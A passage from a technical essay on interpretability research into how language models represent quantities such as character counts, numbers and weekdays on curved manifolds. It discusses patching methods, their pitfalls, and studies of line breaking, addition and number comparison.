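where I is the identity matrix, and D keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts R until the model gives the predicted answers as often as possible, and the researcher measures IIA on new pairs. Comparing k = 1 with k = 2 shows whether a second dimension improves the result.

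Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this kind of training can create a variable that the model doesn't use, by activating a dormant pathway. For example, suppose a hidden state has two entries, x and y. The first, x, is 1 for one answer and −1 for the other, but no later layer uses it. The second, y, is always 0 on ordinary text, but would change the answer if it weren't. Training can find a direction that combines x and y. Replacing the hidden state's value along that direction with the value from an input that has the other answer makes y nonzero, which can change the model's answer even though the model normally computes it elsewhere.

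Now suppose we patch the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 from a run with the state (1, 0) into a run with the state (−1, 0). The part along v comes from the first run and is (0.5, 0.5). The part at right angles to v stays at (−0.5, 0.5), so the patched state is (0, 1). The patch has changed y from 0 to 1, and the answer changes as if v stored the answer. Patching x alone gives (1, 0), which has no effect on the answer, and patching y alone changes nothing because y is 0 in both runs.

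If v lies at an angle φ to the x-axis, the edit sets y to sin 2φ. This is largest at 45°, so training would find this direction on its own.

Patching the whole plane reveals the problem here, because it gives (1, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged. A subspace is therefore suspect if patching it works better than patching the larger space around it. This check is less reliable when the larger space is the whole hidden state, which may also contain the entries that the model actually uses. If it does, both patches change the answer.

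*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes that such results are illusions. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) accepts the problem but argues that its own patching avoids it. Its method chooses subspaces that share as little mutual information as possible, without considering the effect of patching them. In the example above, the coordinates along v and at right angles to it determine each other, so they share one bit if both answers are equally common. The entries x and y share none, so the method would choose those and find no effect.

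This defence works for a whole curve but not for a single direction inside one. The two coordinates of a point on a circle depend on each other, and the separability test of Engels and colleagues measures this dependence. If a researcher starts at (1, 0) and changes only the second coordinate to match (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Patching a single number direction, as in studies of number comparison, therefore needs its own checks.

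The same paper adds that it patches the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, which makes the illusion less likely. The inner layer of an MLP usually has more entries than the residual stream it writes to, so it must contain directions like x that affect nothing. The residual stream doesn't have to contain such directions, although later layers may still ignore some. The paper's remaining argument is that the subspaces make sense on inspection. This argument is weaker, because x in the example would also look meaningful.

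### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS can only rotate the hidden state, and a rotation can't flatten a curve. A nonlinear map, such as an invertible neural network, could do so, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) warn against using one in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm can be fitted to almost any network, so a perfect IIA is no longer evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

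The reason is that a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table. Suppose every prompt produces a different hidden state at the final token. The map can then give each state two labels, one for a supposed variable and one for everything else, and the researcher can choose the labels to suit any algorithm. The researcher "swaps the starting day" by using the map to look up the state with the required pair of labels. If that state makes the model answer "Sunday", the edit succeeds. But the edit only replaces one whole state with another, and it would succeed equally well with an algorithm that the model doesn't follow.

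Wurgaft and colleagues argue that fitting the curve to ordinary hidden states limits this freedom, and it does, because they fitted the curve before they saw the effect of any edit. But their curve passes exactly through the average state for every answer, and a smooth curve can pass through any set of points in any order.

### Smooth steering without a curve

A toy model shows that smooth steering proves little. Each weekday has its own direction, at right angles to the other six, so there is no circle. Each day's logit is ten times the coordinate along its direction.

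Halfway along the straight line from Tuesday to Friday, the model gives each of those two days a probability of 49% and Wednesday 0.3%, so the output seems to jump from one day to the other. If a researcher instead steers along a smooth curve drawn through the points for Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, the output passes through all four days in order, and each day has a probability above 99.9% at its own point. This looks orderly, but the researcher chose the order of the days when drawing the curve.

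Smoother steering is mainly evidence that the edited states are close to states the model ordinarily produces. To test the curve itself, the researcher should leave one day out when fitting it. If Wednesday is left out and the remaining days lie on a circle, the fitted curve still passes close to Wednesday's position, and the model should answer "Wednesday" there. If each day instead has its own direction, the curve never moves in Wednesday's direction, and the probability of "Wednesday" stays under 1%. Wurgaft and colleagues' curves include every answer, so their results can't distinguish between these cases.

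Sarfati and colleagues approximated the probe direction for a mean of 350 from the directions for 300 and 400, which wouldn't work if each mean had an unrelated direction. This result is about what a probe can read, so it doesn't show what the model does after an edit.

It also helps to vary the value separately from how ordinary the state is. Moving a point around the circle changes the day while keeping the state ordinary, and moving it outwards makes the state unusual without changing the day. If only ordinariness mattered, moving the point outwards would disturb the answer. In their sweep, Engels and colleagues made both kinds of edit and found that the answer followed the angle. The evidence that a model uses its weekday plane is therefore stronger for Mistral at layer 5 than for Llama 3.1 at layer 28.

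The layer at which the representation is edited also matters. Engels and colleagues changed the representation of the day in the question before the model had added the duration, so the later layers had to compute with the new day. Wurgaft and colleagues connected averages at layer 28, where they are already grouped by answer and only four layers remain to turn them into words. They name the control of intermediate quantities as future work. Even an early edit doesn't show which attention heads and MLPs read the curve, or what they do with it.

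## Tracing how the model reads the curve: character counting and addition

Researchers find out what a model computes from a curve by examining the attention heads and neurons that take the curve as input. These components provide the strongest evidence that the model uses the curve, because their weights existed before anyone looked for one, whereas a researcher can tune a probe or a trained subspace until it fits a hypothesis.

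### What to look for in heads and neurons

An attention head determines how much information the current token takes from each earlier token. It multiplies the hidden state x at the current token by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and the hidden state y at an earlier token by a matrix W_K to get a key. The score for the earlier token is the dot product (W_Q x) · (W_K y). The softmax function then turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1.

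Suppose x contains a point on one curve and y a point on another. The researcher can pass every pair of points through the two matrices and tabulate how well they match. If the head compares the two quantities, the best matches should form a diagonal band, where the quantities differ by a fixed amount. Another head in the same layer serves as a control. If the control head shows the same band, the band comes from the curves and not from what the first head does with them.

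An MLP neuron first computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. Plotting this sum against the quantity shows what the neuron reads from the curve. If the curve is a helix, the plot should be the sum of a straight line and waves with the helix's periods. The neuron's output vector gives the direction in which it writes to the residual stream.

The weights show only what a component would do with a given input. The researcher also has to check that the component receives such inputs on ordinary text and that removing the component changes the model's output.

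### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

Gurnee and colleagues, who first published their study of character counting in October 2025, chose a task that is common in training text. Source code, emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model has to predict where each line ends. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

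The text never states its line width, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. In the study's main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line, which ends with "also called", has 42. The next word would be "aluminum", which takes ten characters including its space and full stop, so the line has to end.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching but made little progress. In hindsight, they were probing for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They then used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with ten million features. Ten of them track the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count grows.

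A linear probe for the character count reached an R² of 0.985. Yet the average hidden states for the 150 counts form a twisting curve, and six principal components hold 95% of their variance. If all line widths were equally common in the test text, the probe's R² would correspond to a typical error of about four characters. A classifier with a separate direction for each of the 150 counts had a typical error of five. A single weighted sum therefore recovers the count about as well as 150 of them, so the model doesn't need a curve just to make the count readable.

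Two interventions show that the model uses the subspace. In one, Gurnee and colleagues set the leading components of the count averages to zero at a single early layer, using a random subspace of equal size as the baseline. Removing the count subspace greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. They caution that such a subspace could usually contain other features too, but consider this less likely here because the model tracks the count at almost every token.

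The other intervention changed the count. In the "aluminum" example, they subtracted the average hidden state for the true count and added the average for another count. They did this at three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens, giving the earlier token a count six lower. Editing only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This matches the edit to a point on the curve in the previous section. But they report no matching edit to a point on a straight line, so the result doesn't show that the bend matters.

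### Heads that rotate one curve onto another

The evidence about the bend comes from attention. Line-break tokens have their own curve, which represents the width of the line that just ended. To detect that the current line is nearly full, the model has to compare the character count at the current token with the width at an earlier line break.

Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for the count and 150 for the width, and compared the probes' directions. In the residual stream, the directions for equal values matched best, but their cosine similarity reached only about 0.25. Passing the probes through the query and key matrices of one particular head raised the maximum to about 1 and aligned each count most closely with a slightly larger width. A random head from the same layer produced almost no structure.

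They call this a boundary head. It rotates the count curve until each count lines up with a line width a few characters larger, so it attends to the earlier line break when the current line is almost full. The same rotation works for every line width. This requires a single matrix that can slide the whole curve along itself, which is possible for the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku but generally not for the curves in the toy simulation of ripples.

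#### Could a straight line do the same?

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a one-dimensional code couldn't support this comparison. On a single direction, a matrix can only scale the count i and the width k, so the score would be their product. That product has no natural threshold, because a full 50-character line and a quarter-full 100-character line would both score 2,500.

This argument assumes that the head's only inputs are the two numbers, but hidden states also contain parts that hardly vary from token to token. If the query contains i and a constant, and the key contains k and a constant, the head can multiply each number by the other side's constant to produce a score of i − k plus an offset. The softmax compares this score with those of other tokens, which supplies the threshold. The head could therefore use a straight-line code to detect an approaching boundary.

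The table compares these two codes with a circle that completes one turn every 200 characters. On the circle, a 9° rotation shifts the best match by five characters.

| Count i | Width k | Characters left | Product i·k | Difference i − k + 5 | Circle, rotated by 9° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 1,250 | −20 | 0.81 |
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 2,250 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 2,500 | 5 | 0.99 |
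| 25 | 100 | 75 | 2,500 | −70 | −0.59 |
| 95 | 100 | 5 | 9,500 | 0 | 1.00 |

For a given line width, the difference changes linearly with the character count, so it can provide a signal that strengthens steadily towards the end of the line. It can't peak when exactly five characters remain, but a score based on the circle can. A curve is therefore necessary for a score that peaks at a chosen distance from the boundary, though not for detecting the boundary itself.

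The diagonal band of high cosine similarities doesn't show which code the head uses, because cosine similarity ignores length and a straight line that doesn't pass through the origin can also produce such a band. For example, the points (1, i) and (1, k) have the most similar directions when i = k, although their dot product, 1 + ik, grows with k.

Two other observations are harder to explain with a straight line, and together they are good evidence that the boundary heads read more than one direction. In these heads, similarity falls and then rises again as points get farther apart, as it does on the rippled curve, whereas on a straight line it would fall steadily. On real text, each head's response also peaks at its own distance from the end of the line of text. A direct test would move the count averages onto their best-fitting straight line and check whether the heads' attention still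 peaks in the right places.

Gurnee and colleagues also argue that a straight line has too little resolution. If neighbouring counts have to be a distance δ apart to stand out from noise, a line for 150 counts is 149δ long, while a circle with the same spacing is about 48δ across. This is a good reason for a model to bend the line, but it matters less if the model doesn't need to tell neighbouring counts apart. The early layers don't reliably distinguish them, since the classifier there was typically off by five characters.

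#### From the boundary to the line break

A layer with boundary heads usually has about three of them, each with a different offset. One head has similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain, so it can't distinguish these cases by itself. Each head's outputs lie almost on a straight line, but the sum of the heads' outputs follows a curve in two dimensions and separates all the distances. After finding one such head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that the model would need others to produce the curve, and then found them.

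The final decision about whether to break the line needs much less curvature. About 90% of the way through the model, the characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate bends. The word fits if it is no longer than the number of characters remaining, and a flat boundary through the combined space can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real data, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. Two straight lines at right angles would have worked as well, so the argument for curvature in this task depends on the earlier comparison between count and width.

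### How the model builds the count

The model has to construct this curve because a character count isn't a property of any token. Five heads in the first layer construct much of it. Each attends to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head switches after about four tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so this head's output represents about 16 characters while it attends to the line break. Later in the line, its output represents a higher count, corrected if recent tokens are longer or shorter than average.

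Each of these heads writes almost along a single direction, and the bend appears only in the sum of their outputs. Together, the five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with six more heads from the first two layers.

Gurnee and colleagues also used this account to predict a mistake the model would make. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks sections in files that record code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length, it drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or separators, and many of them also drew the counting heads' attention away from the line break. These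 results support the account of the heads, but not specifically the claim that they need a curve. The study also leaves open how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one estimate.

### Looking for the same curve in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so others have looked for the counting curve in open models. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a study from the company T-Tech, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters. They measured how often each model predicted a line break in the right place, then trained a linear probe for the count at every layer. At the best layer, they also measured how much of the variance in the average hidden states three principal components explained:

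| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best R² of the probe | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (range for the Gemma-3 family) | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (range for the GPT-2 family) | 0.36 | 78.8% |

GPT-2 failed at both the task and the probe, and its average hidden states formed a less orderly curve. The largest GPT-2 model did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, so size doesn't explain these results. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that differences in training data are the cause.

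The measurements are only loosely related in the other rows. A linear probe reads the count slightly better from Pythia-160m than from Pythia-410m, but the smaller model predicts far fewer line breaks. Gemma-3-4B has a low probe score even though its family does well on the task. Its average hidden states are also the most concentrated in three components, so a compact plot is weak evidence of how well a linear probe can read the count.

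Using a single line width is a more serious limitation. If every line has room for 150 characters, the count and the number of characters remaining always add up to 150, so probing can't show which of them the model represents. In Llama-3.1-8B, the plotted points turn through about 290° over a line, which Sinii and Balagansky describe as a period of about 155 characters and connect to the line length. But smoothness alone can produce an arch that turns through as much as 270° when its axes have equal scale. They describe their probing as correlational and don't report any boundary heads, but they did find features that respond to limited ranges of positions, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

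Bassi and Tomar looked for rotating heads in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, but for other quantities: the magnitude of numbers, the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, and row and column positions in tables. They found one-dimensional curves where a model can work out the quantity from the token itself, and representations with more dimensions or no clear order where it has to combine several positions or extract meaning. Character counting doesn't fit this pattern, because it requires adding up the lengths of many tokens and still produces an orderly curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

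For indentation, rotation was 4 to 10 times as strong in Qwen3-4B as in the Gemma models, and the heads preserved the order of the levels (rank correlation of at least 0.77). For number magnitude, the correlation in Qwen3-4B's rotating heads was at most 0.23. A head can therefore transform a set of points strongly without comparing the quantity, so researchers have to check whether the head preserves the order of the values as well as how strong the rotation is.

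Training history offers another kind of evidence. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to break synthetic text at a fixed width. The counting curve emerged suddenly, at the same time as the model began to break lines accurately. We would expect this timing if the model uses the curve, but some other change in training could also have caused both.

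### Fast and slow waves in addition

For addition, researchers began with the outputs of a model's components. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, trained GPT-2-XL further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74% of new sums right. They converted the output of each attention and MLP module into scores for the possible answers, and split these scores into waves. Then they removed either the slow waves or the fast ones, meaning those with periods of about 10 or less, and measured the model's accuracy:

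| Outputs edited | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without the slow waves from the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right last digit. Without the fast waves from attention, the errors were smaller than 6. So in this model, the MLPs mainly estimated the size of the answer, and attention mainly determined its last digit.

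Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2-small on addition from scratch, and it reached only 53.95% accuracy. When they gave it number embeddings from a pretrained model and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs. The pretrained embeddings contain waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, but they also contain everything else the pretrained model learned about numbers. The filters acted on what each module contributes to the answer, so they don't show what the modules read from the hidden states.

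### Scoring the helix against rival shapes

Kantamneni and Tegmark addressed this by inserting fitted shapes at the start of the computation. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, mainly in GPT-J, which got 80.5% of them right. For the sum a + b, they ran the model on a different first number, replaced the hidden state at that number with the fitted point for a, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer rose. They compared the nine-term helix with the true hidden state, the same number of principal components, circles without the straight-line term, and a polynomial with the terms a, a² and so on up to a⁹. They also applied the fits to five other tasks. The table gives the effect at each fit's best layer:

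| Task | True state | Helix | Circles | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

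For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the true state, and the polynomial recovers 37%. A polynomial of degree nine can fit any gentle curve but not ten waves between 0 and 99, so this gap is strong evidence that the model uses the fast waves. A straight line is a special case of the polynomial, so it would probably not have done better. The circles do almost as well as the helix, so the helix's straight-line term contributes little.

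The result depends on the task. For rounded division by 5, the polynomial does as well as the helix, and the principal components do better than both. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that numbers have further structure that the helix does not capture.

They also fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%, and the helix still outperformed the principal components. In a separate test of continuity, they left out all numbers ending in 3 and found that these fell in roughly the right places. But they used only the period of 100 for this test, and any smooth arrangement of the numbers would have passed it.

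### The Clock algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds two numbers by adding their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. Nanda and others had earlier described this algorithm in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. For 37 + 25, it works like this:

| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle of 25 | Sum of the angles | What the angle says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
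| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | It is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | Its remainder after division by 5 is 2 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | Its last digit is 2 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 90° | 223.2° | It is 62, or 62 plus a multiple of 100 |

The circles with shorter periods make the result more robust. If the angle on the circle with a period of 100 is off by 10°, it gives a number almost three away from 62. But 62 is the only nearby number that ends in 2, so the circle with a period of 10 corrects the error.

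GPT-J does this computation at the last token of the prompt. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b there. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. At some layers, inserting a fitted nine-term helix for a + b worked better than inserting 27 principal components.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also examined the neurons that read these helices. When they fixed all but about 1% of GPT-J's neurons at their averages, the model could still answer 80% of the prompts. They described the input of each important neuron as a combination of straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b, where the waves have the helix's four periods. This formula has 27 adjustable numbers, compared with 10,000 possible sums, so it can't fit arbitrary inputs. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted ones preserved about 75% of the performance.

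They were unable to find the step that combines the two angles. The hidden states contain cosines and sines, not angles, and adding the vectors for two numbers doesn't add their angles. With a period of 10, the vectors for 37 and 25 point to 252° and 180°, and their sum points halfway between them, to 216°. The trigonometric identity

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

gives the right answer, but it requires multiplying parts of one helix by parts of the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs do this, but couldn't isolate it. Other methods also exist. Small transformers sometimes use the halfway angle in what researchers call the Pizza algorithm. The helix for a + b also had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that this model may use additional methods.

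GPT-J's errors are consistent with its fast circles being accurate and its slow ones less accurate. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Errors of −10 weren't more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, so a failure to carry doesn't explain them. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model makes these errors when it turns the helix into an answer.

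To find out why a model would use circles, they tried adding numbers along the best straight line in GPT-J's hidden states. The line fit the numbers almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997, but it was too imprecise for addition, and fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 came out right. For the numbers 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of 1.6 per number and 2.2 per sum. If the errors are normally distributed, about 18% of sums should fall within half a unit of the correct answer, which is consistent with the result.

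### Months and weekdays: a circle that the addition doesn't follow

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August, it computes 8 + 6 = 14 in base ten, and later layers convert 14 into February. It doesn't use a clock algorithm, which would turn halfway round a circle of twelve, although the circles of months and weekdays seem ideal for one.

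They used DAS to locate each variable at the last token. Before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the month or the number of months with over 95% success. After that MLP, success for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer worked almost every time, so the MLP must combine the two inputs. A probe found no reliable circle of answers at this token until layers 22 to 25, but it covered only the five leading principal components and could have missed a weaker circle.

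Swaps between tasks are better evidence. Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the hidden state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, and the model answered "February". Copying from the question about August into an addition prompt made the model produce 14, and sometimes 114. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers, so this part of the hidden state can't represent only the month. When the model gave the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, the swap still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. They had trained the subspaces only for their effects within each task, so a dormant pathway is a less likely explanation for these transfers.

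This is consistent with the weekday interventions of Engels and colleagues, who edited the circle at the day's own token in early layers, where Feucht and colleagues also found it. The model can use the circle to identify the day named in the question, even though it doesn't later do the addition by rotating around the circle.

The addition itself uses circles, but their periods are those of the decimal system. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on ordinary sums, then used them to steer the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. But to do this, they had to move the hidden states to ten times their usual distance from the circles' centres, so the edited states were far from those the model normally produces.

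In the MLP of layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, write to the subspace for the sum. Removing these neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while keeping only these neurons in that MLP left accuracy at 86%. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period.

These neurons also carry out part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find. Llama-3.1-8B has gated MLPs, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum responds to the month, day or hour and the other to the number added. For example, one neuron's first sum is active when the hour is a multiple of five, and its second is active when the number added leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The product is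 large only when both are active, as for six hours after 15:00, and the answer then also leaves a remainder of 1. This looks more like handling separate cases than applying a trigonometric identity. In ordinary addition, both sums in every neuron respond to both numbers, which makes the mechanism there less clear.

Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and they didn't trace how the model turns 14 into February. This conversion seems to be the weak point. A follow-up, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), found that the model always answered month questions correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 36.3% of the time across all sums up to 96. The paper also reports that further training on these questions made the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 clearer, so the model improved its decimal method.

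The clearest sign that the bends matter comes from two of the 28 neurons, which respond to whether the sum is odd or even. No weighted sum can separate odd from even numbers that lie on a straight line. When Feucht and colleagues removed only these two neurons, probability shifted from the correct answer to its immediate neighbours.

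## Testing whether a straight line inside the curve is enough: number comparison

A curve often contains a direction along which its quantity only increases. In the helix formula, the first entry, which is the number itself, gives such a direction. If the model uses only this direction for a task, its answers would stay the same even if the circles were removed. To test this, a researcher moves the hidden state along this direction and along the rest of the curve separately.

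### Patching the line and the bend separately

The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one number and stores the hidden states h and h′ at that number. P is again the projection onto the curve's subspace, and u is a direction of length one inside it. Three patches use the same layer, token and prompts:

| Patch | New hidden state |
|---|---|
| Direction only | h + uuᵀ(h′ − h) |
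| Rest of the curve | h + (P − uuᵀ)(h′ − h) |
| Whole curve | h + P(h′ − h) |

PCA, regression and DAS can each suggest a different u, because they look for the most variance, the best prediction and the largest effect on the output. The researcher should try all three and score them on new numbers. The results can then form several patterns:

| Direction only | Rest only | Whole curve | What it suggests |
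|---|---|---|---|
| works | fails | works | The direction is enough for this task |
| fails | works | works | The task reads something else on the curve, such as the last digit |
| fails | fails | works | The task combines the two, for example by reading an angle |
| works | works | works | The quantity is available in both places |
| works | fails | fails | The rest counteracts the direction, or the patch activates a dormant pathway |

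The third pattern is typical of a circle. In the earlier example of moving a state from (1, 0) to (0, 1), patching only the second coordinate gave (1, 1), which is an eighth of a turn from the starting point instead of a quarter. Patching only the first gives (0, 0), which has no angle.

If patching the rest of the curve has no effect, the edit may be too weak. The researcher can check this by making the same patch on a task that requires that part of the curve, such as saying whether the number is even.

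### How Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger number

In a September 2026 study, Hindupur and colleagues patched single directions and whole hidden states, but did not patch the rest of the curve on its own. Their prompt gives one solved example and asks for the larger of two numbers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

The hidden states after layer 13 form a visible curve at the first number's last digit. DAS used 128 examples to find a direction u in these states, and the component along u rises with the number, roughly as its logarithm. A second training run found almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99.

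The paper illustrates the patch with the pairs (60, 10) and (3, 10). Suppose the component along u is exactly the natural logarithm. On (3, 10), the model compares 1.10 with 2.30 and answers 10. Patching in the component along u from the run on (60, 10) raises the first value to 4.09, so the model treats the first number as larger. It answers 3, not 60, because the patch changes which position the model chooses, and the model still takes the number from the prompt.

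The experiments used 400 such pairs of prompts, all with two-digit numbers. A patch succeeded if the model's answer began with the first digit of the number in the newly winning position. The table gives the IIA when the two prompts differed in the first number and when they differed in the second:

| Patch | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| u at the first number, layer 13 | 0.940 | – |
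| Whole state at the first number, layer 13 | 0.072 | – |
| Whole state at the second number, layer 13 | 0.000 | 0.980 |
| Direction v₁ in the output of one attention head, layer 14 | 0.460 | 0.000 |
| Direction v₂ at the second number, layer 13 | 0.000 | 0.790 |
| Plane of v₁ and v₂, layer 14 | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| Whole state at the second number, layer 14 | 0.825 | 0.985 |

Replacing the state at the second number after layer 13 has no effect if only the first number differs. The same replacement after layer 14 succeeds 82.5% of the time, so layer 14 must bring in information about the first number. Head 14 of that layer brings in at least part of it by attending to the first number, whatever its value, and writing that number's size along v₁. The second number's size already lies along v₂, which is almost at right angles to v₁. The residual stream adds the two, so the hidden state contains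 a point in a plane, with one coordinate for each number.

Patching this plane works almost as well as patching all 3,584 dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues also set the two coordinates to the averages for chosen pairs of numbers, and the model's answers changed as predicted.

MLP neurons then make the comparison. Out of 37,888 neurons in layers 14 and 15, twelve ranked among the twenty most important both when the first number differed and when the second did. The six in layer 14 respond to limited ranges. For example, one marks a region of number pairs, and another detects that the second number is larger, but only within a certain range. The six in layer 15 combine these local results and respond to which number is larger across the whole range. Holding all twelve at their unpatched values greatly weakened the effect of patching the plane.

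Their output forms a single direction that encodes the result of the comparison. When fitted on prompts that differed in the first number, this direction had an IIA of 1.000 on new prompts of that kind and 0.655 on prompts that differed in the second number.

### Why the 94% needs care

In the table, patching u succeeds 94% of the time, but patching the whole state at the same token succeeds only 7%. Both patches set the component along u to the same value, so also changing the other dimensions must cancel most of the effect. Some of those dimensions therefore affect the answer, but the experiment can't show whether they belong to the curve.

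A dormant pathway would produce the same pattern. Each number's first digit has its own token, and neither patch changes that token. This could explain why the whole-state patch is weak, but not why u alone is so strong. Hindupur and colleagues treat the whole-state patch as a reference, not an upper limit. They acknowledge that DAS can find shortcuts, but argue that the heads and neurons they identified partly address this concern.

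I find the results at the second number more convincing evidence for straight lines than the 94%. There, the plane never does better than the whole state, and v₂ came from PCA, which doesn't use the model's answers.

A second reason for caution is that the numbers in each test were at least ten apart, so the first digit always settled the comparison. Pairs with the same first digit, such as 42 and 47, make up about a tenth of all ordered pairs. The model compares them correctly, but the patches didn't cover them. One direction is most likely to be too imprecise for close pairs, and the rest of the curve is most likely to help with them.

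### Comparing three numbers

With three numbers, the model repeats the comparison as it reads. At the second number, it records whether that number is larger than the first. At the third, it records whether that number is the largest of the three. For 30, 70 and 50, it records "yes" and then "no", so the answer is 70. For 90, 20 and 50, it records "no" both times, so the answer is the first number, 90.

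At the third number, Hindupur and colleagues found one direction for each of the three numbers. Two attention heads copy the earlier numbers to this position, and neurons in layers 14 and 15 again make local comparisons. Patching the direction for the second number had little effect here, which is consistent with the idea that the model evaluates the second number at that number's own position.

At the end of the prompt, a head in layer 20 attends to the largest number. Patching two principal components there had as much effect as patching the whole state. These patches rarely changed the final answer, so Hindupur and colleagues measured the shift in the logits instead. They leave open how the head finds the right number, but suggest that the model may check the records from last to first and stop at the first "yes".

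### Sufficient but perhaps not necessary

Hindupur and colleagues claim only that these directions are sufficient to change the answer. The model may have other ways to compute the same answer, so removing a direction might not change it.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) connects this distinction to the direction of the patch. Inserting a state from a correct run into a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Inserting a corrupted state into a correct run tests whether the original state was necessary. In the guide's example, restoring one neuron was enough to restore the behaviour. Corrupting any one of three parts (that neuron, an attention head or the input embeddings) broke it, so all three were necessary but only the neuron was sufficient.

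Conversely, when a model stores several copies of a quantity, each copy can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose three copies each add 4 to a score in the correct run and −1 in the corrupted run, and the model answers "first" if the total is above zero. The corrupted total is −3. Patching one copy raises it to 2 and changes the answer, so each copy is sufficient. Deleting one copy from the correct run lowers the total from 12 to 8 and leaves the answer unchanged, so no single copy is necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, neither measure sets a limit on the other.

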